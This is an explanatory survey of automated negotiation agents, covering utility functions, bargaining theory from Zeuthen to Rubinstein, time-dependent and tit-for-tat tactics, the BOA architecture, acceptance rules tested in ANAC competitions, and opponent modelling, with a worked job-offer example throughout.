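# Automated negotiation agents, from the ANAC competitions to learned dialogue negotiators

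## What does a negotiating agent do, and what makes a deal good?

Automated negotiation is bargaining by computer programs. Each program, or agent, acts for one party and trades proposals with the other side's agent until the two agree or one of them gives up. The field draws on economics, game theory, social psychology and artificial intelligence. Researchers have tried it on problems such as buying and selling online, balancing the load on an electrical grid, finding parking spaces and dividing jobs among Mars rovers. They hope that agents will spare people the time and awkwardness of haggling. Agents may also find better deals, because a program can consider far more possible agreements than a person would.

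A negotiating agent must decide whether to accept the offer in front of it and, if it declines, what to offer instead. It will choose a better counteroffer if it has some idea of what the other side wants. The agent's acceptance strategy evaluates incoming offers, its bidding strategy picks the next offer, and its opponent model is its estimate of the other side. *What to Bid and When to Stop* (Baarslag, 2014) separated more than twenty existing agents into these three components on the Genius simulation platform.

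### The model

The parties negotiate over a set of issues, each of which has a set of possible values. The issues and their values make up the domain, which both agents know. A deal picks one value for every issue. Each agent has a private utility function that scores every possible deal, usually from 0 to 1, by how good it is for the agent's party. A domain and a utility function for each party make up a scenario.

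Most work uses an additive utility function. The agent scores the chosen value on each issue from 0 to 1, multiplies each score by a weight for how much the issue matters, and adds up the results:

u(deal) = w₁ · e₁(value on issue 1) + … + wₙ · eₙ(value on issue n)

Here the e's are the scores and the w's are the weights, which sum to 1. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025), a paper on bargaining among several agents, still describes this additive function as a common choice. It is quick to compute, but it cannot express a link between issues. For example, a job candidate may care about working from home only when the salary is too low to live near the office, and no additive function can capture that preference. Researchers use non-linear functions for such cases, but these take more computing time.

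A party that makes no deal still has a fallback, such as another job or supplier. The utility of that fallback is the party's reservation value, and a rational agent neither offers nor accepts a deal worth less to it.

Negotiating agents usually follow the alternating offers protocol. One agent proposes a complete deal, and the other accepts it, makes a counteroffer or walks away. After a counteroffer, the first agent has the same choices, and they continue in turns. Aydoğan, Festen, Hindriks and colleagues (2017) tested a version for more than two parties in *Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*. In that version, an agent can accept only the most recent offer, so once somebody makes a counteroffer, nobody can accept the earlier one.

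A deadline pushes the parties towards agreement. Without some such pressure, each could wait for ever, or try thousands of proposals just to see how the other reacts. If the deadline passes, the negotiation ends without a deal, which is called an impasse. The deadline can be a number of rounds or a time on a real clock. With a clock, an agent that thinks for longer about each offer can make fewer of them. Designers can also add a discount, which makes late deals worth less. In Baarslag's version, a deal with utility u, reached at time t, is worth u · dᵗ, where t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline and d is a number between 0 and 1, the same for both parties. With d at 0.5, a deal worth 0.7 at the start is worth just under 0.5 at the halfway point and 0.35 at the deadline, so a mediocre deal made early can be worth more than a good one made late.

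### A job offer with nine outcomes

For example, a candidate and an employer might negotiate over two issues, salary (low, middle or high) and remote days per week (0, 2 or 4). The candidate scores the three options on each issue 0, 0.5 and 1, in that order, and the employer scores them 1, 0.5 and 0. The candidate cares more about salary, giving it a weight of 0.7 and remote days 0.3, while the employer's weights are the reverse. Both have a reservation value of 0.3.

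For instance, a high salary with two remote days gives the candidate 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 and the employer 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The table lists all nine outcomes. The last column shows the product of the two parties' gains over their reservation values, with a dash for any deal that one of them would refuse.

| Salary | Remote days | Candidate | Employer | Sum | Pareto-efficient | Product of gains |
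|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | yes | – |
| Low | 2 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.8 | no | – |
| Low | 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | no | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 1.2 | yes | 0.0275 |
| Middle | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | no | 0.04 |
| Middle | 4 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.8 | no | – |
| High | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | yes | 0.16 |
| High | 2 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 1.2 | yes | 0.0275 |
| High | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | yes | – |

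Splitting both issues evenly looks fair and gives each side 0.5. A high salary with no remote days gives each side 0.7, because each gives way on the issue it cares less about. Compared with the even split, the candidate loses 0.15 on remote days and gains 0.35 on salary, while the employer loses 0.15 on salary and gains 0.35 on remote days.

A deal is Pareto-efficient if no other deal would be better for one party without being worse for the other. The even split fails this test, because both sides prefer high salary with no remote days. Five of the nine outcomes pass, but a deal can pass and still be one-sided. Low salary with no remote days leaves the candidate with nothing, yet it passes because any change would make the employer worse off.

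Social welfare is the sum of the two utilities, and it is highest, at 1.4, for the same good trade. The sum ignores how utility is divided, so a middle salary with no remote days (1.2) scores higher than the even split (1.0), even though the first deal leaves the candidate barely better off than no deal.

The Nash point, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the deal with the largest product of gains over the reservation values. For a given total gain, the product is smaller when the gains are less equal, so it reverses that last ranking. The even split scores 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, while middle salary with no remote days scores only 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.0275. High salary with no remote days scores much higher than both, at 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. It is the best deal here on all the measures, but in other scenarios the best deal can depend on the measure used.

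Some definitions, including Baarslag's, multiply the utilities and leave out the reservation values. Both methods give the same answer in this example. But if the employer had a second applicant and a reservation value of 0.75, the plain product would still be highest for high salary with no remote days, which the employer would now reject. Only middle salary with no remote days would still leave both sides better off than an impasse.

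### Why the good trade is hard to find

The good trade is easy to spot in the full table, but neither agent has it. The candidate's agent knows its own column but not the employer's. It does not know the employer's weights, or even which issue the employer puts first, and in the standard set-up it starts without even a probability estimate of them.

Suppose the candidate's agent makes the natural guess that the employer weighs the issues just as the candidate does but wants the opposite on each. Under that guess, the two utilities sum to 1 in every outcome, so one side's gain is always the other's loss. High salary with no remote days would then seem to give the employer only 0.3, no better than an impasse, so it would hardly seem worth proposing. An even split would seem the obvious compromise. If the employer's agent makes the same guess about the candidate, the two agents can settle on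 0.5 each and never find out that 0.7 each was available.

A scenario's opposition is how far it sets the parties against each other. One way to measure it is the distance from the ideal point, where both parties would get 1, to the nearest possible outcome. In the job example, that distance is about 0.42. If both parties actually had the same weights, it would be about 0.71.

Agents that negotiate one issue at a time, such as salary, can't trade a concession on that issue for a gain on another. Fatima and colleagues, whose work Baarslag summarises, compared negotiating the issues as a bundle, in parallel, and one after another, and found that the bundle gave the best outcomes.

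With only nine outcomes, two agents can reach a deal by each working down its own list from best to worst. Both arrive at high salary with no remote days on their third offer. This is harder in real domains. Ten issues with five values each make almost ten million possible deals, far too many to work through before the deadline. Domain size is still an active topic, and de Jonge's *Introduction to Automated Negotiation* (2025), a textbook that is still being expanded, gained a chapter on large and complex domains in November 2026. Even with nine outcomes, an agent that sees the other side conceding has a reason to stop conceding itself. If the employer insists on middle salary and no remote days, a candidate who keeps working down the list reaches that deal on its sixth offer, and the employer gets 0.85.

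An agent that reveals its preferences can end up with a worse deal. If the candidate honestly discloses its weights and reservation value and the employer discloses nothing, the employer can choose the deal that is best for itself among those the candidate would still accept. That deal is again middle salary with no remote days, which gives the employer 0.85 and the candidate 0.35, half of the 0.7 the candidate could have had.

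Baarslag opens with a real case from 1899, when the chemist Leo Baekeland went to see George Eastman of Kodak about selling his photographic paper business. Baekeland planned to ask for $50,000 and doubted he would get even half. Eastman happened to speak first and offered $1 million.

Asking both sides to disclose everything does not solve the problem either, because they can lie. An employer that is truthful about its weights but invents a rival applicant worth 0.8 can insist on middle salary with no remote days. A candidate that invents a rival job worth 0.8 can just as plausibly insist on high salary with two remote days. If both bluff and neither backs down, they reach no deal and get 0.3 each.

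### Where the field came from

Economists were asking what two rational bargainers would agree on long before anybody tried to program one. In 1930 the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed a rule for who should give way next. Each party compares what it would lose by accepting the other's offer with what it would lose if the talks broke down:

risk = (utility of own offer − utility of the other's offer) / (utility of own offer − reservation value)

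A party with a high ratio would lose almost as much by giving in as from a breakdown, so it can stand firm. The party with the lower ratio concedes just enough that the other has to make the next move. Suppose the candidate asks for a high salary with two remote days, and the employer offers a high salary with none. The candidate would lose 0.15 by accepting the employer's offer and 0.55 from a breakdown, a ratio of 0.27. The employer would lose 0.35 by accepting the candidate's offer and 0.4 from a breakdown, a ratio of 0.875. The candidate has the lower ratio, so it should concede.

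Suppose the candidate gains A over its reservation value from its own offer and a from the employer's offer. The employer likewise gains B from its own offer and b from the candidate's. The candidate's ratio is then 1 − a/A and the employer's is 1 − b/B. The candidate's ratio is smaller exactly when a × B, the product of the two parties' gains from the employer's offer, is larger than A × b, the product from the candidate's offer. The party whose offer has the smaller product therefore has to concede, and the offers move step by step towards the deal with the largest product.

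That deal is the Nash point. Nash had derived it differently in 1950, by listing conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet, such as efficiency and equal treatment of parties in equal positions, and proving that only one solution meets them all. Harsanyi (1956) linked the two theories in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*. He restated Zeuthen's theory in terms of utility and, as Bishop (1964) put it in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining*, showed that it implies the same outcome as Nash's.

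Saraydar (1965), in *Zeuthen's Theory of Bargaining*, objected that Zeuthen's rule works over several rounds only if the parties "almost perversely ignore" the concessions they have already seen. In every round, each party weighs giving in completely against holding firm, as though the other side had not just conceded and would not concede again.

According to *Principles of Automated Negotiation* (2014), Ingolf Ståhl first analysed the alternating offers protocol in 1972, for a pie that the parties can cut in only a limited number of ways, and Ariel Rubinstein followed in 1982 with a pie that they can cut anywhere. The pie shrinks with every round, and *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011) works through the case where the number of rounds is limited. With a single round, the first party asks for everything and the second accepts, having nothing to gain by refusing. Suppose there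 are more rounds, and the pie shrinks to 0.8 of its size after each one. With two rounds, the second party can demand the whole remaining pie in the last round, so the first party must offer 0.8 at once and keep 0.2. With three rounds, the first party makes the last offer and can keep 0.84. For bargaining without a deadline, Rubinstein found a single stable answer, in which the first party gets 1/(1 + 0.8), or about 0.56. The less the pie shrinks between rounds, the closer this comes to the equal split that Nash's solution prescribes. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), which presents a framework for testing agents built on language models, bases its measure of efficiency on Rubinstein's result.

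All of these calculations require both parties' utilities, so an agent that doesn't know the other side's utilities cannot compute that side's risk or locate the Nash point. Computer scientists started from roughly this problem.

In the early 1980s, researchers in distributed artificial intelligence, who study how separate programs can work on problems together, built systems that assumed agents would cooperate. In Reid Smith's Contract Net, for example, one agent announces a task, others bid for it, and the announcing agent awards the job. The bidders have no interests of their own to protect. By the end of the decade, some researchers had dropped that assumption. *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1989) applied game theory to agents that had only partial information about each other and might lie.

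The pair often used the example of two postmen who can swap letters before they set out and who each want to walk as little as possible. In one case, each would walk 8 units alone, but a single round of 8 units covers every address. If both are honest, they toss a coin for the round, and each expects to walk 4 units. If the first postman hides a letter, his declared round is only 6 units long, so he can refuse any deal that has him walk 8. The other postman then has to walk the whole round, while the first secretly walks 2 units to deliver the hidden letter. One remedy is to have the postmen bargain over the odds of the coin toss. The liar then has a 3 in 8 chance of walking the full round and a 5 in 8 chance of walking 2 units, so he expects to walk 4.25 units, more than if he had told the truth. Designers can choose rules that make lying pointless in some kinds of task-sharing, but this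 approach fails in others.

Online trade gave automated negotiation a commercial purpose from the 1990s on. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent belong to different owners and often bargain only over price, between the least the seller would take and the most the buyer would pay. Neither agent will reveal its limit, and neither can work out an equilibrium without knowing the other's limit. Designers therefore turned to rules of thumb that don't require this information. In 1998, Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nicholas Jennings published a family of such rules, with formulas that calculate the next offer from the time left and the other side's behaviour.

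## How does an agent decide what to offer and when to accept?

Faratin, Sierra and Jennings developed the rules in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* while working on agents for British Telecom. Before the company could quote a price for a customer's network, several departments, each with its own agent, had to agree on who would do what and by when. The customer service agent, for example, bargained with outside firms over the price, quality and timing of a credit check. It did not know the firms' utilities, or even whether a deal was possible, so each rule, or tactic, relies on one thing the agent can observe.

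### Conceding as time runs out

A time-dependent tactic lowers the agent's demands as the deadline approaches, whatever the other side does. In the version that Baarslag gives, the agent calculates a target utility at every turn:

u(t) = Pmin + (Pmax − Pmin) · (1 − F(t)), where F(t) = k + (1 − k) · t^(1/e)

Here t is the share of the time used. Pmax is the highest utility the agent asks for, and Pmin is the lowest. F(t) is how far the agent has moved from Pmax to Pmin. The constant k sets the first offer, and when k is 0 the agent opens at Pmax. The agent then offers a deal with a utility as close as possible to its target utility.

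The number e determines when the agent concedes. An agent with e below 1 concedes very little until near the deadline. Researchers call it a Boulware agent, after Lemuel Boulware, a General Electric executive known for making trade unions a single firm offer. When e is 1, the target falls in a straight line. An agent with e above 1, called a Conceder, makes most of its concessions early.

In the job example, the candidate has k at 0, Pmin at 0.3 (its reservation value) and Pmax at 1. At half time, a Boulware candidate with e at 0.2 has conceded 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of the range, so its target is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.97, or 0.98. A linear candidate has conceded half the range, and a Conceder with e at 5 has conceded 0.5^0.2, or 87%. The table shows what each would offer.

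| Candidate's agent | e | Target at half time | Closest deal | Worth to candidate | Worth to employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulware | 0.2 | 0.98 | High salary, 4 remote days | 1 | 0 |
| Linear | 1 | 0.65 | Middle salary, 4 remote days | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Conceder | 5 | 0.39 | Middle salary, 0 remote days | 0.35 | 0.85 |

With its reservation value of 0.3, the employer could accept only the Conceder's offer. Nobody is offering the good trade, a high salary with no remote days, at this moment. The linear candidate offered it earlier, from about 32% to 46% of the way through, and the Boulware candidate will offer it from about 80% to 86%. The Conceder moved past it in about the first 2% of the time.

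Suppose both sides can make many offers, and each accepts any offer at least as good as the one it is about to make. Two linear agents then agree on the good trade about a third of the way through the negotiation, while two Boulware agents take until about 80%. If deals lose value over time, with d at 0.5, the 0.7 that each side gets is worth 0.56 to the linear agents and only 0.40 to the Boulware agents. A Boulware candidate does better against a Conceder employer. By the 37% point, the employer is offering a high salary with two remote days. The candidate holds out until 64%, when its own demand has dropped to the same deal, and gets 0.85 to the employer's 0.35.

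Holding out is riskier when there are few rounds. If a candidate with e at 0.02 can make only 20 evenly spaced offers, it will still demand a high salary and four remote days in its last one, so two agents like this would never reach a deal.

Faratin and colleagues had buyers and sellers bargain over a price in 200 randomly drawn settings, all of which left room for a deal. They played each of nine groups of tactics against all the others. With long deadlines, tactics that conceded at a roughly steady rate had the best average result. The researchers had expected Boulware agents to do best there, but those agents reached far fewer deals, though they got good prices when they reached one. Steady concession also did best with short deadlines, where Conceders overtook Boulware agents. When the researchers penalized every message, Conceders did better than Boulware agents even with long deadlines.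 These rankings depend on which agents take part. The Boulware agents in the main experiment were very rigid, and less rigid ones did better.

The experiment compared a few curves without showing which curve is best. Baarslag, Hadfi and colleagues noted in *Optimal Non-adaptive Concession Strategies with Incomplete Information* that most time-based curves are rules of thumb, and derived the best concessions against particular types of acceptance strategy.

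In the 1998 work, a tactic produced a value for a single issue, such as price, whereas Baarslag's formula sets a target for the whole deal. The difference matters when both sides can gain by trading one issue for another. A candidate who conceded linearly on salary and remote days separately, at the same rate, would have conceded half of each by halfway through the negotiation. The offer would then be the even split, a middle salary with two remote days. With a target for the whole deal, the candidate can concede on remote days and hold firm on salary.

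### Responding to the other side, or to scarcity

Behaviour-dependent tactics are forms of tit for tat, in which an agent answers a concession with a concession. In the relative version, the agent matches the proportional change in the other side's offers. If a seller cuts its price from £100 to £90, a buyer that last offered £45 multiplies this by 100/90 and offers £50. In the absolute version, the buyer raises its offer by the same £10 to £55, give or take a random amount that helps the two sides avoid getting stuck. An averaged version uses the change over several past offers, so one odd move has less effect.

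Matching concessions by percentage favours the buyer. In the example, the seller cut its price by £10 and the buyer raised its offer by only £5. If the buyer moves first, from £45 to £50, a seller with the same tactic goes from £100 to £90, so it gives up £10 in response to the buyer's £5. Faratin and colleagues identified this effect after buyers in an early run of their experiments did better than sellers with every tactic. The gap shrank when they removed the tit-for-tat agents, and the rest disappeared when they chose at random which side would make the first offer.

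Baarslag points out that tit for tat has another weakness when there are several issues, because equal steps can reduce the two sides' utility by different amounts. If the employer moves from no remote days to two, it gives up 0.35 in utility, while a candidate who responds by moving from four days to two gives up only 0.15.

A relative tit-for-tat agent repeats its offer if the other side does, so two such agents could keep repeating their offers until the deadline. In the 1998 experiments, agents that imitated their opponents used a time-dependent tactic until they had enough past offers to copy. They never came first, but they did fairly well with both long and short deadlines, while the rankings of most other tactics changed a good deal.

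Resource-dependent tactics treat other things that can run out, such as money or the number of parties willing to deal, like a deadline. One version replaces the time formula with F = k + (1 − k) · exp(−r), where r is the amount of the resource left. Suppose r is the number of employers the candidate is talking to, with the other settings as before. With three employers, F is 0.05 and the candidate's target is 0.97. With only one, F is 0.37 and the target falls to 0.74. Another version keeps the time formula but moves the deadline, which gets later when there are more parties to talk to and earlier as the talks continue.

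An agent can combine tactics by taking a weighted average of the prices they produce. Suppose a seller's time-dependent tactic gives £96 and its tit-for-tat tactic gives £92. If the seller gives the time-dependent tactic three times as much weight, it will ask for £95. The agent can also change the weights during the negotiation, for example to turn gradually from a Boulware agent into a Conceder as the deadline gets close. Faratin and colleagues defined these mixtures but tested only the pure tactics.

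### One turn, step by step

In a large domain, hundreds of deals may be close to the agent's target. These deals are worth about the same to the agent, but they may be worth very different amounts to the other side. A simple time-dependent agent picks one of them at random. An agent with an opponent model can instead offer the one it estimates is best for the other side, which makes acceptance more likely while giving up little or no value.

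Baarslag, Hindriks and colleagues, in *Decoupling Negotiating Agents to Explore the Space of Negotiation Strategies*, made this the basis of a standard design, the BOA architecture. The letters stand for bidding strategy, opponent model and acceptance condition. When an offer arrives, a BOA agent goes through these steps:

1. It adds the offer to its record of the negotiation and updates its opponent model.
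2. The bidding strategy decides how much to ask for and collects deals that are worth about that much to the agent.
3. The opponent model estimates what each of these deals is worth to the other side, and the bidding strategy uses the estimates to choose a provisional counteroffer.
4. The acceptance condition decides whether to take the other side's offer. If not, the agent sends the counteroffer.

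Leaving acceptance until last wastes some effort, because the agent may prepare an offer it never sends. However, many agents need their next offer ready because they judge an incoming offer by comparing the two.

Suppose the employer has just offered the even split at half time, and the linear candidate considers all the deals worth between 0.6 and 0.7 to itself. There are two, a middle salary with four remote days (0.65) and a high salary with none (0.7). An accurate opponent model estimates that they are worth 0.15 and 0.7 to the employer, so the candidate chooses the high salary with no remote days. The even split is worth only 0.5 to the candidate, so it declines and sends its counteroffer. If a poor model gives the employer the same weights as the candidate, it estimates the two deals at 0.35 and 0.3. The candidate then picks the middle salary with four remote days, which the employer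 will refuse. This is worse than picking at random, which would have given the candidate an even chance of proposing the high salary with no remote days.

Checking every deal in a large domain takes time, so the agent in *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* uses a genetic algorithm instead. The algorithm starts with a set of deals and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones.

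### When to accept

An agent can bid well and still do badly if it accepts at the wrong moment. Agent Smith came last of seven in the first Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) in 2010 because of a mistake in its acceptance code. *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation* (Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker, 2013) surveyed the acceptance rules that agents were using and tested them against each other.

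The most common rule in their survey was to accept an offer worth at least as much as the agent's own next offer. Some agents compare the opponent's offer with their own previous offer instead. Either rule can include some leeway, so the agent accepts an offer that falls slightly short. Other agents accept anything above a fixed threshold, or accept any offer once a certain share of the time has passed.

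For example, suppose that at half time the employer offers a high salary with no remote days, worth 0.7 to the candidate. Under the next-offer rule, a linear candidate that is about to ask for 0.65 accepts, but a Boulware candidate that is about to ask for 1 does not. With a fixed threshold, both candidates accept if the threshold is 0.6 and refuse if it is 0.8, regardless of their bidding strategy.

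Baarslag and colleagues also designed a combined rule that accepts everything the next-offer rule would accept. After a set time late in the negotiation, it also accepts an offer that is at least as good as any other in a recent period equal in length to the time remaining. When 98% of a three-minute negotiation has passed, 3.6 seconds remain, so the agent looks back over the last 3.6 seconds. The other side's offers in that period are a guide to what it will offer in the time left. The researchers also tried a variant that required an offer to beat the recent average and another that required it to match the best offer since the start.

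The researchers tested 102 acceptance rules, counting different settings of the same rule separately. They took the bidding strategies of three leading ANAC 2010 agents and replaced the agents' own acceptance rules with each test rule in turn. The opponents used the bidding strategies of all seven entrants but could not accept offers, so only the agent under test could close a deal. The agents played both sides of four scenarios with between 27 and 1,600 possible deals, including a laptop sale and a tobacco-control agreement between England and Zimbabwe. With 15 repeats, each rule went through 2,520 negotiations of up to three minutes. Deals did not lose value over time, and both sides scored 0 if they reached no deal.

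An agent's average score in this set-up is the share of negotiations in which it gets a deal, multiplied by the average utility of those deals. A strict acceptance rule raises the average utility but leads to fewer deals. The table shows some of the results.

| Acceptance rule | Average score | Negotiations ending in a deal | Average utility of a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.9 | 0.343 | 36% | 0.952 |
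| Threshold of 0.2 | 0.492 | 100% | 0.492 |
| Threshold of 0.55 (the best threshold) | 0.619 | 92% | 0.671 |
| Anything after 95% of the time | 0.648 | 100% | 0.648 |
| At least as good as own next offer | 0.683 | 81% | 0.843 |
| The same, with some leeway | 0.737 | 89% | 0.830 |
| Combined, best offer since the start, after 99% | 0.737 | 93% | 0.796 |
| Combined, recent average, after 98% | 0.754 | 100% | 0.757 |
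| Combined, recent best, after 98% | 0.762 | 100% | 0.764 |

Fixed thresholds did poorly, partly because the best threshold depends on the scenario. It was about 0.6 in a negotiation over bicycle parts, where the two sides' interests were strongly opposed, and between 0.7 and 0.8 for two people choosing groceries together. The next-offer rule adjusts to the agent's own demands, but it relies on the bidding strategy to concede enough before the deadline. Almost a fifth of the negotiations using this rule ended without a deal.

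The combined rule avoided nearly all of those failures. It scored 12% more than the plain next-offer rule, but only about 3% more than the version with leeway. It also beat the agents' original acceptance rules, which averaged 0.737. Waiting for an offer as good as the best one received since the start led to more impasses, because the other side may make a generous offer once and never repeat it.

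The set-up favoured rules that accept late, because deals kept their full value until the deadline. With a discount, the best time to accept may be much earlier, and an agent whose fallback is also losing value may do best to walk away. The choice of rule also mattered more than usual because the opponents could not accept offers, whereas a normal opponent can prevent an impasse by accepting. Despite these limits, *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* later included the combined rule among the settings that a program can tune. The rule can use either the recent best or the recent average, and it starts in the last tenth of the negotiation.

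Another approach is to compare the current offer with what the agent can expect if it waits, which is an optimal stopping problem. Suppose the other side's offers are random and equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. If only one more offer is coming, waiting is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should accept anything better than that. If two more are coming, there is an even chance that the first will beat 0.5, in which case it is worth 0.75 on average. Otherwise the agent waits for the last one, which averages 0.5. Waiting is therefore worth 0.625, and with three offers to come it is worth about 0.70. The agent should start with a high threshold for accepting and lower it as fewer offers remain.

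Real opponents don't make random offers, so an agent has to predict what they will do. The optimal stopping rule in the BOA study by Baarslag and colleagues used Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that projects a trend forwards and estimates how uncertain the projection is.

### Taking agents apart

The BOA design lets researchers swap parts between agents, but only if each agent is built from separate components. Baarslag and colleagues rebuilt 21 agents from the 2010, 2011 and 2012 ANAC competitions this way. For instance, they replaced each piece of code that decided whether to accept an offer with a call to a separate acceptance component, which they could exchange for another.

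Some agents were difficult to separate into components. In The Negotiator, bidding and acceptance depended on the same target utility, so the researchers had both components read it from a shared store. They could detach only the bidding strategy of CUHKAgent, the 2012 winner. Gahboninho and BRAMAgent judged how similar deals were but did not estimate the other side's utility, so their opponent models had to stay inside their bidding strategies. The researchers left out two other agents, including one that chose its offers from those of 17 other agents.

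They then checked that the rebuilt agents behaved like the originals. They held the random choices constant, replaced the clock with a set number of rounds, and ran each rebuilt agent and its original against the same four predictable opponents. All the rebuilt agents made the same moves as their originals except AgentMR and AgentLG, whose originals decided whether to accept before preparing an offer. In tournaments against the clock, where slower code could leave an agent time for fewer offers, a rebuilt agent's average utility differed from the original's by at most 0.015.

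With working parts from so many agents, the researchers looked for better combinations. They paired each agent's bidding strategy with three opponent models and 15 acceptance rules, and tested the combinations in six domains against the eight ANAC 2012 agents. An acceptance rule has no effect on the offers until it accepts, so they could test all the rules in a single negotiation. The program recorded when each rule would have accepted and continued negotiating.

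New parts improved 16 of the 19 agents in this experiment. IAMcrazyHaggler gained 0.19 in average utility and rose from twelfth place to fourth, and HardHeaded gained 0.134 and rose from ninth to third. The top agents had less room to improve. Gahboninho gained 0.006 and CUHKAgent 0.001, differences too small to mean much, especially since the researchers picked the best of many combinations. They also removed discounts and reservation values from the domains because the 2010 agents could not handle them. But the approach also worked in competition, where a BOA agent called The Fawkes won ANAC 2013.

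Most of the improved agents did best with the optimal stopping rule. Which of the three opponent models an agent used made very little difference, and improving its acceptance rule often helped more than improving its opponent model.

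## How does an agent learn what its opponent wants, and does it help?

An agent can't see its opponent's utility function, but it can infer what the opponent wants from its offers. A candidate that keeps asking for a high salary, for example, probably wants one. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2015) surveys methods for building an opponent model from such clues. The methods estimate one or more of the opponent's acceptance strategy, deadline, preferences and bidding strategy.

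### What an agent can learn

When two parties bargain only over price, learning the acceptance strategy mostly means learning the reservation value. A seller that knows the most a buyer would pay knows every price the buyer would accept. The oldest and most popular method, by Zeng and Sycara, starts with a list of possible limits and gives each one a probability based on past negotiations. Suppose a seller believes that a buyer's limit is equally likely to be £60 or £80, and the buyer opens at £50. If 20% of buyers with the £60 limit and 60% of buyers with the £80 limit open at that price, the probability of the £80 limit rises from 50% to 75%. The seller's estimate of the limit, which is the average of the two weighted by probability, rises from £70 to £75.

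With several issues, the agent also needs to know how the opponent ranks the possible deals. It can estimate the chance that the opponent would accept each deal. Oshrat and colleagues did this with a database of negotiations involving people. They assumed that anybody who proposes a deal would also accept it, and that similar deals have similar chances of being accepted.

Knowing the opponent's deadline is useful because an agent that can wait longer can stall until the opponent gives way. Agents often concede sharply just before their deadline and stop near their reservation value, so many methods estimate both from the same curve of offers. The methods in the survey did this only for single-issue negotiations and relied on strong assumptions about the opponent's strategy.

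An agent that learns the opponent's bidding strategy can predict the opponent's next offers. If the agent knows the general formula the opponent uses, such as the time-dependent one, it only has to estimate the parameters, such as e. Otherwise it can use statistical forecasting or a neural network trained on past negotiations. Prediction is difficult because the opponent may change its behaviour in response to the agent's offers.

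Some methods classify the opponent instead of estimating each quantity separately. Lin and colleagues gave their agent a short list of possible preference profiles, and the agent chose the one that best fitted the offers. This works well only if the opponent resembles a profile on the list.

An agent facing an unknown opponent has to learn everything about it during the negotiation. Most agents that learn an opponent's preferences this way use one of two methods, according to Hendrikx's thesis, *Evaluating the Quality of Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiations*. Frequency models count what the opponent repeats, and Bayesian models compare its offers with a set of hypotheses about its preferences. Many agents used neither. The thesis includes an early version of the BOA study, in which researchers took apart 17 agents. Only five had a preference model that the researchers could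 detach, and Agent K, the winner of ANAC 2010, had none.

### Counting what the opponent repeats

A frequency model assumes that an opponent offers the values it likes more often, and that it is slower to change its position on the issues it cares about most. A simple version works like this:

1. It starts by giving every issue the same weight.
2. When an offer arrives, it compares the offer with the previous one and adds a little to the weight of each issue that has stayed the same.
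3. It scores each value by how often the opponent has offered it, divided by the count for the most frequent value on that issue.
4. It rescales the weights to sum to 1 and uses them with the scores to estimate what any deal is worth to the opponent.

In the job example, suppose the candidate offers a high salary with four remote days, then with two, then with none. The employer's agent starts with a weight of 0.5 for each issue and adds 0.1 whenever the candidate repeats the previous offer on that issue. After the second offer, the weights are 0.6 for salary and 0.5 for remote days, or 0.55 and 0.45 after rescaling. After the third, they are 0.7 and 0.5, or 0.58 and 0.42 after rescaling. The agent correctly ranks salary above remote days but underestimates the difference, since the candidate's true weights are 0.7 and 0.3.

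This can help the employer as early as the second offer. Suppose its agent is aiming for a deal worth between 0.65 and 0.7 to the employer, and two deals fall in that range: a low salary with two remote days, or a high salary with none. The candidate has offered a high salary twice and two remote days once, so the model estimates that the low-salary deal is worth 0.45 to the candidate and the high-salary deal 0.55. The employer's agent can then propose the high salary with no remote days before the candidate does.

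The scores are much cruder than the weights. By the third offer, each number of remote days has come up once, so all three get the same score, as though the candidate had no preference among them. The model also scores a middle salary no higher than a low one, because the candidate has offered neither. The counts become more informative in longer negotiations, and two programs can exchange thousands of offers in less than a minute.

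The inference about weights fails if the candidate does not concede first on the less important issue. Suppose the candidate cares most about remote days, with a weight of 0.7, but its agent works through all the options for remote days before it changes the salary. The first two offers are the same as before, so the employer's agent again proposes a high salary with no remote days. That deal is now worth only 0.3 to the candidate, no better than an impasse. A middle salary with four remote days would have been a much better first concession for this candidate, worth 0.85 instead of 0.65. An agent can also create a false pattern to mislead the other side.

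### Testing hypotheses about the opponent

A Bayesian model starts with many possible descriptions of the opponent and gives each one a probability. It then raises the probability of those that best explain the offers. Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008), in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, built each description from a ranking of the issues and a rule for scoring the values on each issue. The score could rise from one end of the range to the other, fall, or peak somewhere in between. They turned the ranking into weights with this formula:

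weight = 2r / (n(n + 1))

Here n is the number of issues and r is the issue's rank, with 1 for the least important. For two issues, the weights are 1/3 and 2/3.

To judge a hypothesis, the model needs some idea of what each offer is worth to the opponent, but that is what it is trying to learn. Hindriks and Tykhonov solved this by assuming that the opponent starts with its favourite deal and then concedes. In their calculations, the expected utility u′ falls by 0.05 per round, so u′ = 1 − 0.05t, where t is the round number, starting from 0. The model then calculates how well each hypothesis h fits the offer:

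P(offer | h) is proportional to exp(−(u′ − u(offer | h))² / 2σ²)

Here u(offer | h) is what the offer would be worth to the opponent if h were true. The probability of the offer under h is highest when this value matches the expected utility, and σ sets how much mismatch the model allows. A low σ makes the model learn faster but also more likely to settle on a wrong answer if the opponent does not concede as expected. Finally, the model multiplies each hypothesis's previous probability by the probability of the offer under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

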